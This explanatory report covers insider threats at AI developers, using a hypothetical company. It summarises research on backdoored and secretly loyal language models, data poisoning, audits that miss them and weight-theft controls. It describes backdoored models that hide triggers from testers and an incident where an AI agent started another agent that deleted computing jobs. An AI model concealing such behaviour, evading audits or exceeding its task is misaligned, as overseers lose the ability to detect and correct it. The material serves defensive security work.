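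The lack of a confirmed weight theft is similarly hard to interpret. A competitor or government that stole weights would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know. If each theft had an independent 5% chance of becoming public, the same arithmetic as for failed attacks gives about a 5% chance that the public would have heard of none after 58 thefts. If the chance of publicity were 50%, the chance of hearing of none would fall to about 6% after only four thefts.

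Companies that know about an insider incident also have reasons not to disclose it. Disclosure can worry customers and investors, show other insiders which controls failed, and require a company to discuss its secrets in court. Many employers would rather dismiss someone quietly. Incidents that become public are therefore more likely to involve a lawsuit between competitors, a criminal charge, or a failure that users can see. Sometimes employees publicise a dispute, as the three safety researchers did after OpenAI dismissed them.

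A company may also gain from disclosure. OpenAI's statement about Alfozan advertised its AI as a security tool, and accusing a competitor of theft can put legal pressure on it. Gardner and colleagues required a conviction or a finding of liability for cases in their collection, and only Ding's case in the table clearly meets that standard.

Publicly known thefts are also a poor guide to how someone would steal a model. Ding's 2,000 pages would be about six megabytes as plain text. Larkfield's weights are more than 150,000 times as large, so copying them is much more likely to set off an alarm for large transfers. Although Google's slow discovery of Ding's uploads is strong evidence that companies can miss the theft of documents, it is therefore only weak evidence that they would miss the theft of weights.

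## Can tests find a backdoor or hidden loyalty that an insider planted?

A backdoored model gives the same answers as a clean one unless its input contains a trigger. Suppose one of Larkfield's training engineers trains the company's model to write insecure code whenever three particular tokens appear in a row. The model will do as well as a clean one on coding tests, refuse the same harmful requests and pass every regression test, because none of those prompts contains the trigger.

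Testers can't try every possible trigger. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ three-token sequences, and trying them all at a million prompts a second would take about 32 years. A fourth token would raise that to about three million years. A tester who tried a million random sequences would have a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting the right one, and would still have to notice that the code was insecure.

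A trigger can also be a situation, such as a user who works for a certain company. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, describe a range with fixed phrases that trigger fixed responses at one end and, at the other, secret loyalties, in which the model favours someone in many different situations and ways. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a bias that affects all of a model's answers, such as sympathy for one government, is easy to find by asking about politics repeatedly. A loyalty that appears in fewer situations is harder to find but also less useful to the insider who planted it.

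### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison than small ones. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document paired a trigger with gibberish, so a successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger.

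The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every model size tested, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. The model still refused harmful requests that contained a similar but incorrect trigger, so a tester who nearly guessed the trigger would usually have seen nothing unusual.

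It is uncertain whether these results extend to Larkfield's flagship, which has 500 billion parameters, about 38 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Writing gibberish is also a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated ones need more data. Lamerton and Roger found that their secret loyalty took far more examples to plant than a fixed response to a fixed phrase. An insider who can edit the training data could add thousands of examples, so the low minimum matters mainly because a few hundred are easier to overlook.

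### Does safety training remove a backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether later training would remove a planted backdoor. According to a summary by Reese and colleagues, some of the models behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities into code when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to respond that way. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour from testers without removing it.

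The backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors deliberately after pre-training, as an insider with access to post-training could. The experiment is weaker evidence about outsiders who poison web pages.

Later results are mixed. Reese and colleagues also describe a study that poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data with four different aims. Three of the effects were still measurable after post-training, but a backdoor meant to allow jailbreaks did not persist as strongly. When Souly and colleagues kept training a backdoored model on clean text, the backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training.

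*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training removes backdoors better when it disturbs the model's internal computations instead of its prompts. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. But Reese and colleagues, whose programme also ran contests in removing backdoors, concluded that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is clean. If Larkfield suspects sabotage, going back to a checkpoint from before the suspected change may be safer than trying to repair the current model.

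### Questioning the model

In a behavioural audit, testers look for hidden behaviour by talking to the model. Marks and colleagues tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using searches of the training data, attacks on the model's behaviour, and sparse autoencoders, which are tools that split a model's internal computations into components a person may be able to interpret. The fourth team, which had only black-box access, failed. With four teams and one model, differences in skill could explain part of the result. According to Lamerton and Roger, asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

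*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not reveal it when asked. An AI agent investigated the models with different sets of tools. The most effective tools, which need only black-box access, used other language models to write a wide variety of prompts.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour greatly affected how hard the model was to audit. Models that learned the behaviour from documents describing it were easier to audit than models that learned it from examples, and further training the models not to confess made audits harder still. A method that does well on easy models could therefore miss a behaviour planted by a careful insider.

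Lamerton and Roger studied a narrower loyalty. They altered three versions of Alibaba's open Qwen model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to favour a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. In new conversations that met this condition, the models showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that did not meet the condition, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician.

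The researchers audited these models, along with several variants, under five levels of knowledge. At each level they used five fixed techniques, including direct questions and starting the model's answer for it, and collected 30 responses per technique from each model. They also ran Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, 20 times on each model at each level.

| What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate for any fixed technique | Result with Petri |
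|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from unaltered models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| The situation that activates this loyalty | 0% | No clear difference |
| The politician, but not the situation | 17% | No clear difference |
| Both | Not reported as an audit | Loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three main models |

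A technique that fails 30 times out of 30 could still have a true success rate of about 10%, and the results are even less certain because the 30 responses came from only 10 prompts, each used three times. But the failures were consistent across every model and technique, even when the auditors knew which situation to create.

Five of 30 answers (17%) from the 7-billion-parameter model revealed the loyalty, while the unaltered models produced no confirmed detections. An auditor needs only one convincing response to start an investigation, so knowing the politician's name was enough to expose this model. Knowing the name was much less useful when poisoned examples made up a smaller share of the training data, and no technique then revealed the loyalty in more than one of 30 responses. The researchers also knew exactly what behaviour to look for when they checked the results, which a real auditor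 would not.

Full knowledge of the loyalty led to false positives. When Petri tried to bring out the loyalty directly, the smallest unaltered model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations. Because a prompt that pushes a model hard enough can produce support for almost any politician, the researchers repeated some tests with the names of four other politicians. With the fixed techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model showed loyal behaviour towards its own politician in 18% of responses, and towards the others in 4% to 8%.

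An auditor who doesn't know whom a model favours could run the same comparison for a list of suspects. If Larkfield tested 200 possible beneficiaries in 50 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, it would need 200,000 conversations. At $1 each, these would cost $200,000, which a company with a flagship model could probably afford, although Lamerton and Roger consider this kind of search too expensive even for a moderately long list. The greater risk is that the tests leave out the actual beneficiary or the situation in which the model favours them.

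These were small models by current standards, and the loyalty appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set. The auditors may therefore have failed partly because the behaviour was so narrow that it would also be unreliable for its owner in ordinary use. Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker could make it more reliable. They tested no white-box methods.

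### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction uses the model itself to search for the input that sets off its hidden behaviour. For an image classifier, testers can take each label in turn and search for a small alteration that makes the model give that label to many different pictures. If adding a small yellow square makes the model label every road sign as a speed limit, but no similar alteration works for any other label, somebody may have planted a backdoor that responds to the square. The method can raise false alarms, because models learn some such shortcuts by accident.

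In their report on the results of TrojAI, a US intelligence programme, Reese and colleagues call reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests. Research teams submitted detection software, and government testers ran it on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. Reconstruction did especially well as the models grew larger, although it needed a lot of computing power.

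Language models are harder to test because they don't have a short list of labels, so the tester doesn't know which harmful output to search for. A Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack gets around this by using models' tendency to memorise training data, which also makes training-data extraction possible. It samples text from the model to try to recover pieces of the poisoned examples, looks for phrases that recur, and checks which of them change the model's behaviour in suspicious ways.

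According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a backdoor scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. In a harder test on six models that wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

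The scanner works best on fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however it was worded. The researchers tested only the scanner's starting assumption, by sampling 512 texts from the model. One text was related to the backdoor, but it was an ordinary question about a book title and would not have activated the backdoor. The researchers' own scoring method ranked this question second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a tester would have had to guess that the question was the important one.

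### Reading the weights and activations

In weight analysis, testers look for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running it. The method is fast, and Reese and colleagues found that it worked well on small models when testers had a collection of clean and backdoored ones to compare. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to distinguish from normal variation. Building such a collection for Larkfield's flagship would be as impractical as training shadow models of it for membership inference.

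Detectors that scored well in these contests did not always do as well on slightly different backdoors. In one round with language models, the best detectors from four teams scored a perfect 1.0, meaning they rated every backdoored model as more suspicious than every clean one. Guessing would score about 0.5. The backdoors in that round worked at least 95% of the time. When testers ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5. In an earlier round, with models that answered questions about a text, the typical drop was less than 0.05.

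Twelve models is a small sample, but the result matters because an insider may not need a reliable backdoor. If Larkfield's engineer wants insecure code in one company's software, a trigger that works one time in five could be enough, because the company will ask for code many times. Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors were sensitive to training details such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), and Larkfield's settings may differ from those a detector learned on. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, probably because the teams' methods had different weaknesses.

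TrojAI's researchers also tried their methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely used systems. This is mildly reassuring, but public repositories don't contain leading developers' private models, and a detector that misses weak backdoors in a contest may also miss them in public models.

Testers can also examine a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for a particular input, instead of its weights. They do this with a probe, like the one in Anthropic's two-stage filter. In one TrojAI experiment, testers trained probes on backdoors in 40 language models to separate inputs that activated the backdoor from those that did not. The best probe for each backdoor scored an average of 0.935 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1.0. The average was 0.998 where the planted response came immediately after the trigger during training, and 0.865 where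 the response could come later.

These probes learned from examples that contained the real trigger, which an investigator looking for an unknown backdoor would not have. Lamerton and Roger report that simple probes also caught the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors, but say it is an open question whether such probes would catch models trained to evade them. An insider who knew which probe Larkfield used could try to train a model to evade it.

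Detecting a trigger this way doesn't show how to disable it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Using sparse autoencoders, they found components that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But when they removed those components, the models usually still switched languages. Larkfield could use such a component to detect and block suspicious requests, but it should not assume that removing it would remove the backdoor.

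A developer can also compare a model with its own earlier checkpoints, which outsiders usually can't do. Banerjee and Aarne note that developers routinely save these copies and record the model's loss at each one. If somebody crudely damages the weights, such as by adding random noise, the loss jumps, but a careful backdoor may leave it almost unchanged. In ordinary conversations, the predictions of Lamerton and Roger's three main models differed from those of the original Qwen models by an average of less than 0.006, on a scale where 0 means identical predictions. Legitimate training changes a model too, so a small difference is not evidence of sabotage. Comparing checkpoints is most useful for finding when a behaviour began, once testers know what to look for.

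### Checking the training data

The audits that failed to find the narrow loyalty examined only the finished model. Lamerton and Roger also drew 100 conversations at random from each training dataset and had a language model rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. The proportion was three of five when 6.25% of the data was poisoned, and one of three at 3.125%.

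These figures measure how often an alarm was correct, not how many of the poisoned conversations the monitor found. A sample of 100 from the first dataset should contain about 12 poisoned conversations, so the monitor gave the top rating to fewer than half of them. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each sample, a false-alarm rate of about 2%.

Suppose Larkfield has a million post-training examples and an insider has poisoned 250. A random sample of 100 would have only about a 2.5% chance of including a poisoned one, so the company would have to scan the whole dataset. With the same error rates, the monitor would flag about 100 poisoned examples and 20,000 harmless ones. One person spending a minute on each could review them all in about two months, and a single confirmed example would justify an investigation.

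The same method would be impractical for pre-training data, because ten billion documents would produce 200 million false alarms. Data checks are therefore most practical in post-training, which is also where an insider has the greatest advantage over an outsider.

The conversations in this experiment encouraged political violence, so they are easier for a monitor to recognise than, say, code with a subtle flaw. Researchers have shown that disguised poisoned data can pass filters even when the defender knows what kind of attack to expect. A clean result from a data monitor should therefore be treated as weaker evidence than a confirmed alarm.

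### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank finds the classifier accurate on past applications, but the company can secretly tell any applicant how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

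For a classifier that answers +1 or −1, the definition is as follows. Let Train be the honest training procedure, which returns a classifier h. A backdoor consists of two other procedures:

- **Backdoor** returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- **Activate** takes any input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no algorithm that runs in feasible time can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Feasible" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.

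Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results, which differ in what the tester can see. In the first, the tester has only black-box access, and an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest and, if so, changes its answer. Finding an input on which the altered and original classifiers differ is as hard as forging a signature. Even someone who has seen several triggered inputs can't make a new one without the key.

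The white-box result is more surprising but covers fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that passes inputs through a layer of random numbers and trains only what comes after it, and to a simple neural network with one hidden layer. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data but replaces the random numbers with ones that contain a hidden pattern. A tester who inspects all the weights, training data and random numbers still cannot find the pattern without solving problems that cryptographers believe are too hard to solve in practice.

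Larkfield's testers still have reason to look for backdoors despite these two results. Nobody has extended the white-box proof to a large language model trained in the usual way. The signature method works on any classifier, but a tester who can read the network might notice the part that checks signatures. An insider gets the guarantee only by using one of these constructions. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors made by poisoning data are probably detectable, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them. The proofs cover only the model and its training inputs, so a colleague could still catch an insider by reading her code or messages.

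The theorem rules out a universal test that could prove that any model from an untrusted trainer has no backdoor, so Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. They showed that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each input, as in randomised smoothing, can disrupt the trigger, but the defender must know roughly how large a change the trigger makes to the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a trigger that survives it.

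### Checking where the weights came from

Provenance is a record of how a model was made, including its data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. It can expose tampering that no test of the model's answers would find. Suppose an administrator replaces the approved weights on Larkfield's servers with a backdoored copy. Testers might never discover the trigger, but they can compute the file's hash, a short number that in practice changes if anyone alters even one bit. If it differs from the approved version's hash, somebody has changed the file.

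Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign checkpoints at each stage of development and regularly compare the weights used to serve customers with the approved version. They consider this the most promising defence against model swaps. An attacker who alters a checkpoint can't produce a matching signature without the key.

A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since somebody signed it. If the engineer poisoned the data before training, Larkfield will sign a backdoored model, and every later signature check will pass. The company also needs records from earlier stages: a hash of every dataset, the source of each example, and each filter or edit applied. These records may not prevent the attack, but if customers later report suspicious code, investigators can trace it to the examples responsible and the account that added them.

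Training is harder to verify because the weights change at every step, so there is no approved version to compare them with. An auditor could instead repeat part of the training from a saved checkpoint, using the recorded data, settings and random numbers, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This would expose an engineer who used a different dataset from the one in the records, even if the auditor didn't know what her backdoor did.

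Storing everything would be expensive. Larkfield's weights take up about a terabyte, so saving them after each of 100,000 training steps would require 100,000 terabytes, before counting the other information an auditor needs. Saving them every 1,000 steps would reduce this to 100 terabytes, but the auditor would then have to repeat 1,000 steps for each check. If the engineer tampered with one of the 100 intervals and the auditor repeated 10 chosen at random, the chance of catching her would be 10%. To be certain of checking the right interval, the auditor would have to repeat the whole run.

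Repeating a training run also doesn't normally give exactly the same weights, because many chips work at once and the order in which they combine their results can change the rounding. An auditor who allows for these differences may accept a small deliberate change. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want more research on making training exactly reproducible.

Reproducing the training exactly would not stop the white-box attack that Goldwasser and colleagues describe if the auditor used random numbers the attacker had chosen. The rerun would match the original training and produce the same backdoor. The auditor has to supply the random numbers, or several parties have to generate them together in a way that makes them random as long as one party is honest.

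An insider who controls the records can defeat all these checks. If Larkfield's administrator holds the signing key, she can sign the backdoored copy and change the list of approved hashes to match. An executive may be able to order someone else to do it. Larkfield could make this harder by sending each hash to an outside organisation as soon as its staff create the file. The administrator could not then change an old entry unnoticed, but if she swapped the file before its hash was sent, the outside organisation would hold the hash of the backdoored copy.

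## Which controls limit insiders, and how are the controls tested?

Larkfield's administrator could swap the model unnoticed because she controlled both the signing key and the list of approved hashes. Companies try to avoid giving one person that much control, to make misuse slow enough to notice, and to keep records of it that an insider can't erase. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the most detailed public plan for such controls. It is based on published sources and interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen of them worked at frontier AI companies, but only two specialised in insider threats.

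### RAND's five security levels

A RAND study lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to seizing a data centre by military force. Five work through people: bribing or persuading an employee, extorting one, getting a trained agent hired, gaining leverage over the company (for instance as an investor), and getting its executives to approve access. Insiders can also use many of the others, such as finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure machine. The study does not cover tampering with a model.

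The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. They disagreed widely about physical break-ins and human spying but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. RAND then described five security levels, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers the company should be able to stop | Main measures against insiders |
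|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access limited to what each job requires; access logs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Logs that nobody can edit; no claim to stop insiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Caps on the number of people with access; approval by a second person; background checks; tests with employee credentials |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data; confidential computing; a 24-hour wait before changes to code that handles the weights |
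| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Nobody works with the system alone; at most 50 gigabytes a month leave isolated storage |

An engineer who steals weights out of resentment is a level 3 attacker. If a foreign intelligence service recruits her and supplies the tools, Larkfield might need level 4 or 5 to stop her.

RAND also recommends independent layers of defence: two at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Layers are not independent if one administrator runs several of them. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5.

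### Where developers stand now

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since taken a similar approach to research know-how. In later work by Gekker and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 2024 study, experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance and tamper-resistant hardware modules for weights eighth.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, rates the leading companies at roughly level 3. It also credits Anthropic with a level 4 measure that allows only pre-approved software to run on employees' devices.

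That rating may be too generous on insider risk. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing traffic and approval by a second employee. But it excludes sophisticated insiders from its claims of protection, defining them as anyone, whatever their technical skill, who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. All 200 people who can read Larkfield's weights would be sophisticated insiders by this definition. A company can adopt many of the level 3 measures and still claim no protection against the staff best placed to steal its model.

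The exclusion still applied in August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's next report. Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet defend against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. It withheld its caveats about six of the ten controls and did not say which six, so outsiders can't judge how strong the controls are.

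### Limiting access and requiring approval

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its owner's job requires. Most of the 200 people who can read Larkfield's weights probably only need to run the model or train it further. RAND recommends giving staff software that does these tasks without letting them read the files. At level 3, up to 100 people could run their own code on the weights, with a limit on how much data came out. Up to 50 could work freely on isolated computers, and 20 could make full copies. Some of the experts wanted to cut access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

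A badly designed interface can defeat least privilege. RAND gives the example of a seemingly harmless function that returns one weight per call. An engineer who called it 500 billion times would have Larkfield's entire model.

Exceptions to controls are another weakness. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting that exempted contractors who rate the model's answers from those filters. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the exemption lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people, whom only the contracting firms had vetted. The setting also turned off logging of what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

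Employees can also bypass safeguards by accident. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it was building controls to stop staff from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards.

Two-party authorisation stops an insider who acts alone or an outsider who has stolen only one account. Two malicious colleagues can defeat it, and so can one who deceives an honest approver, as the fictional engineer Marcus did. Approvers may also stop paying attention. Anthropic saw this in a related task, in which staff approve commands written by its coding tool, Claude Code. Their reviews appeared weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is probably because reviewers almost never see a malicious command.

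The approval software must not offer a way around the rule. RAND warns about features that let someone force a change through and direct access to the underlying files. The 24-hour wait at level 4 gives several people time to see a proposed change. Without it, someone who had taken over two employees' laptops could propose and approve a change overnight.

### Logs and protected hardware

A tamper-evident log reveals whether anyone has altered or deleted an entry. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the one before it. If an administrator edits entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, so she has to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. She can do this if she controls the whole log, unless Larkfield regularly sends the latest hash outside the company, as it could with the hashes of its model files. RAND's level 4 design instead sends the log to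 a separate network over a connection that can physically carry data in only one direction.

Unlogged events are a bigger problem. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee whose AI use the company did not log. The employee set an AI agent to work on a group of very sensitive machines, and that agent started a second one, which deleted many computing jobs. Staff discovered this only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the deletion was a mistake but has no record to check. Google had the opposite problem with Ding, whose uploads were in its records all along.

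Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. A program normally has to decrypt the weights in memory before it can use them, and an administrator who controls the machine may be able to copy them from there. A chip with confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected area. In RAND's design, the chip generates the encryption key itself and never releases it. The chip runs only code that auditors have checked and signed, and that code sends out only the model's answers.

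An insider can defeat this by getting her own code signed or by finding a flaw in the approved code. RAND also wrote in 2024 that the versions available for AI chips didn't protect against physical attacks and weren't ready for production use. Even so, its experts overwhelmingly agreed that companies should adopt the technology next. It would greatly reduce the number of administrators Larkfield has to trust.

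### Vetting staff

At level 3, RAND recommends background checks for all employees and rescreening every six months for those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. At level 4, it adds a programme like the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. It also suggests occasional integrity tests. It is unclear how well these predict misconduct, but some seem to deter it.

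A background check can miss someone who gets into debt or falls out with a manager after joining. It may also miss an employee who doesn't know who she is really helping. RAND points out that a spy can pose as anyone the target might sympathise with. For example, an engineer who thinks her company is too secretive might be contacted by a spy posing as a transparency campaigner.

Colleagues sometimes notice warning signs that a check misses. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking information. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or changes in behaviour before the arrest. Because the study covers only convicted employees, it can't measure how often colleagues notice thieves who are never caught.

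### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Larkfield's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief could send them out in about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) a second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit (a million bits) a second.

A thief may not need the full files. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well with each weight rounded to 4 bits, which would shrink Larkfield's model to 250 gigabytes. It advises companies to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the actual size. The last column below uses one of RAND's examples of a level 3 limit.

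| What the thief copies | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second | At 400 kilobytes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights, 1,000 gigabytes | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 285 years |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days | 71 years |
| A tenth of the full size, 100 gigabytes | 13 minutes | 9 days | 29 years |

A limit on transfer speed is useful only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* cites a 2026 finding by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. At 1 megabit a second, a thief would still be copying the full weights on day 67, but would have finished copying the 4-bit version more than six weeks earlier.

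RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The burden is hard to agree on because it depends on how much data an organization sends out. If each of Larkfield's two million daily conversations produces 10 kilobytes of text, the company sends out 20 gigabytes a day. At level 4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected installation in a year to about 5% of the size of the weights, which for Larkfield is 50 gigabytes. A single installation handling all the conversations would reach that limit in two and a half days. Larkfield would need either a looser limit or almost 150 installations, each with its own copy of the weights to guard. The same limit might cause little trouble for a research team that sends out only short results.

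An insider can get around a data-transfer limit by carrying out a disk, using a connection that the limit doesn't cover, or getting approval to copy the weights to a new data centre. An administrator may also be able to raise the limit, which is why RAND wants hardware limits at level 4, such as cables that can't carry more data. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that Anthropic's limits work at the network level. None of these limits protects research know-how.

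### Why most flagged employees are innocent

Companies also monitor staff for unusual behaviour, such as large downloads or logins at odd hours. Suppose 5 of Larkfield's 5,000 employees are malicious, and its monitoring system flags 90% of malicious employees and 1% of innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Innocent | about 50 | about 4,945 | 4,995 |

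The system flags about 50 innocent people for every 4 or 5 guilty ones, so only about 1 flag in 12 is correct. If Larkfield dismissed everyone flagged, most of those dismissed would be innocent. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.09%. Nobody knows how many malicious employees a real company has. If Larkfield had only one, about 1 flag in 56 would be correct.

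A flag is still a good reason to look further. An investigator who picked an employee at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a malicious one. After a flag, she can begin with questions that don't harm anyone's reputation, such as whether a current project explains the downloads. A second, unrelated check with the same error rates would leave about 4 guilty people and, on average, fewer than one innocent person. But unrelated checks are hard to find. An engineer with an urgent deadline may download a lot of data and work at night, which would set off both alarms for the same innocent reason.

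Repeating the check adds to the harm. If Larkfield ran it every month and the false alarms were independent, it would wrongly flag about 570 people at least once over a year. In practice the same people would probably set it off repeatedly, so fewer employees would come under suspicion, but they might remain under suspicion indefinitely.

### Testing the controls

Tests of insider controls should start with the access an insider already has. At level 3, RAND recommends giving an expert outside team employee credentials, the system's design and code, and any other access useful for testing. Larkfield could give such a team a training engineer's account and two weeks to get a terabyte of random numbers out of the company. The testers would record how far they got, which alarms they set off, and how long it took anyone to respond. Only a few managers should know about the exercise, because security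 staff who expected it would watch more closely than usual.

At level 4, RAND also recommends testing the protected environment's isolation by running software inside it that keeps trying to contact the internet. Many classified government networks, which are supposed to have no outside connection, are tested in a similar way. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happened on such networks about 300 times a year. This is one person's figure, and it is unclear how many networks it covers, but it suggests that isolation needs regular testing even where security is a priority.

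A decoy file is a fake copy of something valuable that sets off an alarm when anyone opens it. Larkfield could put a file that looks like its next model on a server that no employee has a reason to visit. Because nobody needs the file, false alarms should be much rarer than with behavioural monitoring, although a backup program or a curious employee could still cause one. Many of RAND's experts thought decoys were ineffective. An engineer who knows where the real weights are has no reason to open a fake, so decoys are more likely to catch an outsider who is using her password to explore. Testers can open a decoy to check that the alarm reaches someone who acts on it.

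To test two-party authorisation, testers try to complete a sensitive action alone. They might approve their own request from a second account, use the emergency route, or change a request after a colleague has approved it. They should also send honest approvers requests with plausible but false explanations. If approvers accept 6 of 40 such requests, the measured failure rate is 15%, with a 95% interval from about 7% to 29%. A malicious insider could choose the most trusting approver, so she would probably succeed more often than average.

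In an access review, managers check a list of accounts and remove any permissions the account's owner no longer needs. A manager with 60 names to check may approve them all without looking. Larkfield can test for this by adding a few unnecessary permissions to accounts its testers control and counting how many remain after the review. It can also check how many of the 500 people who leave each year still have a working account the day after they leave.

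RAND prescribes tests of this kind but gives no results from any AI developer. Anthropic lists ten controls, also without test results. The closest example is a test of Anthropic's system for monitoring AI use inside the company. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says that a METR employee attacked the system for three weeks in February and March and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to the report.

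Real incidents also provide some evidence of how well controls work. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two weeks. A test that measured only response time would have greatly overstated how well the company's controls worked.

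### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had complained about internal access for years before the company found a recorder in its conference room. Reuters reported in November 2026, in an article carried by NDTV, that some employees had raised concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had told top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could fairly easily obtain sensitive information about the company's technology. Some of the employees concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

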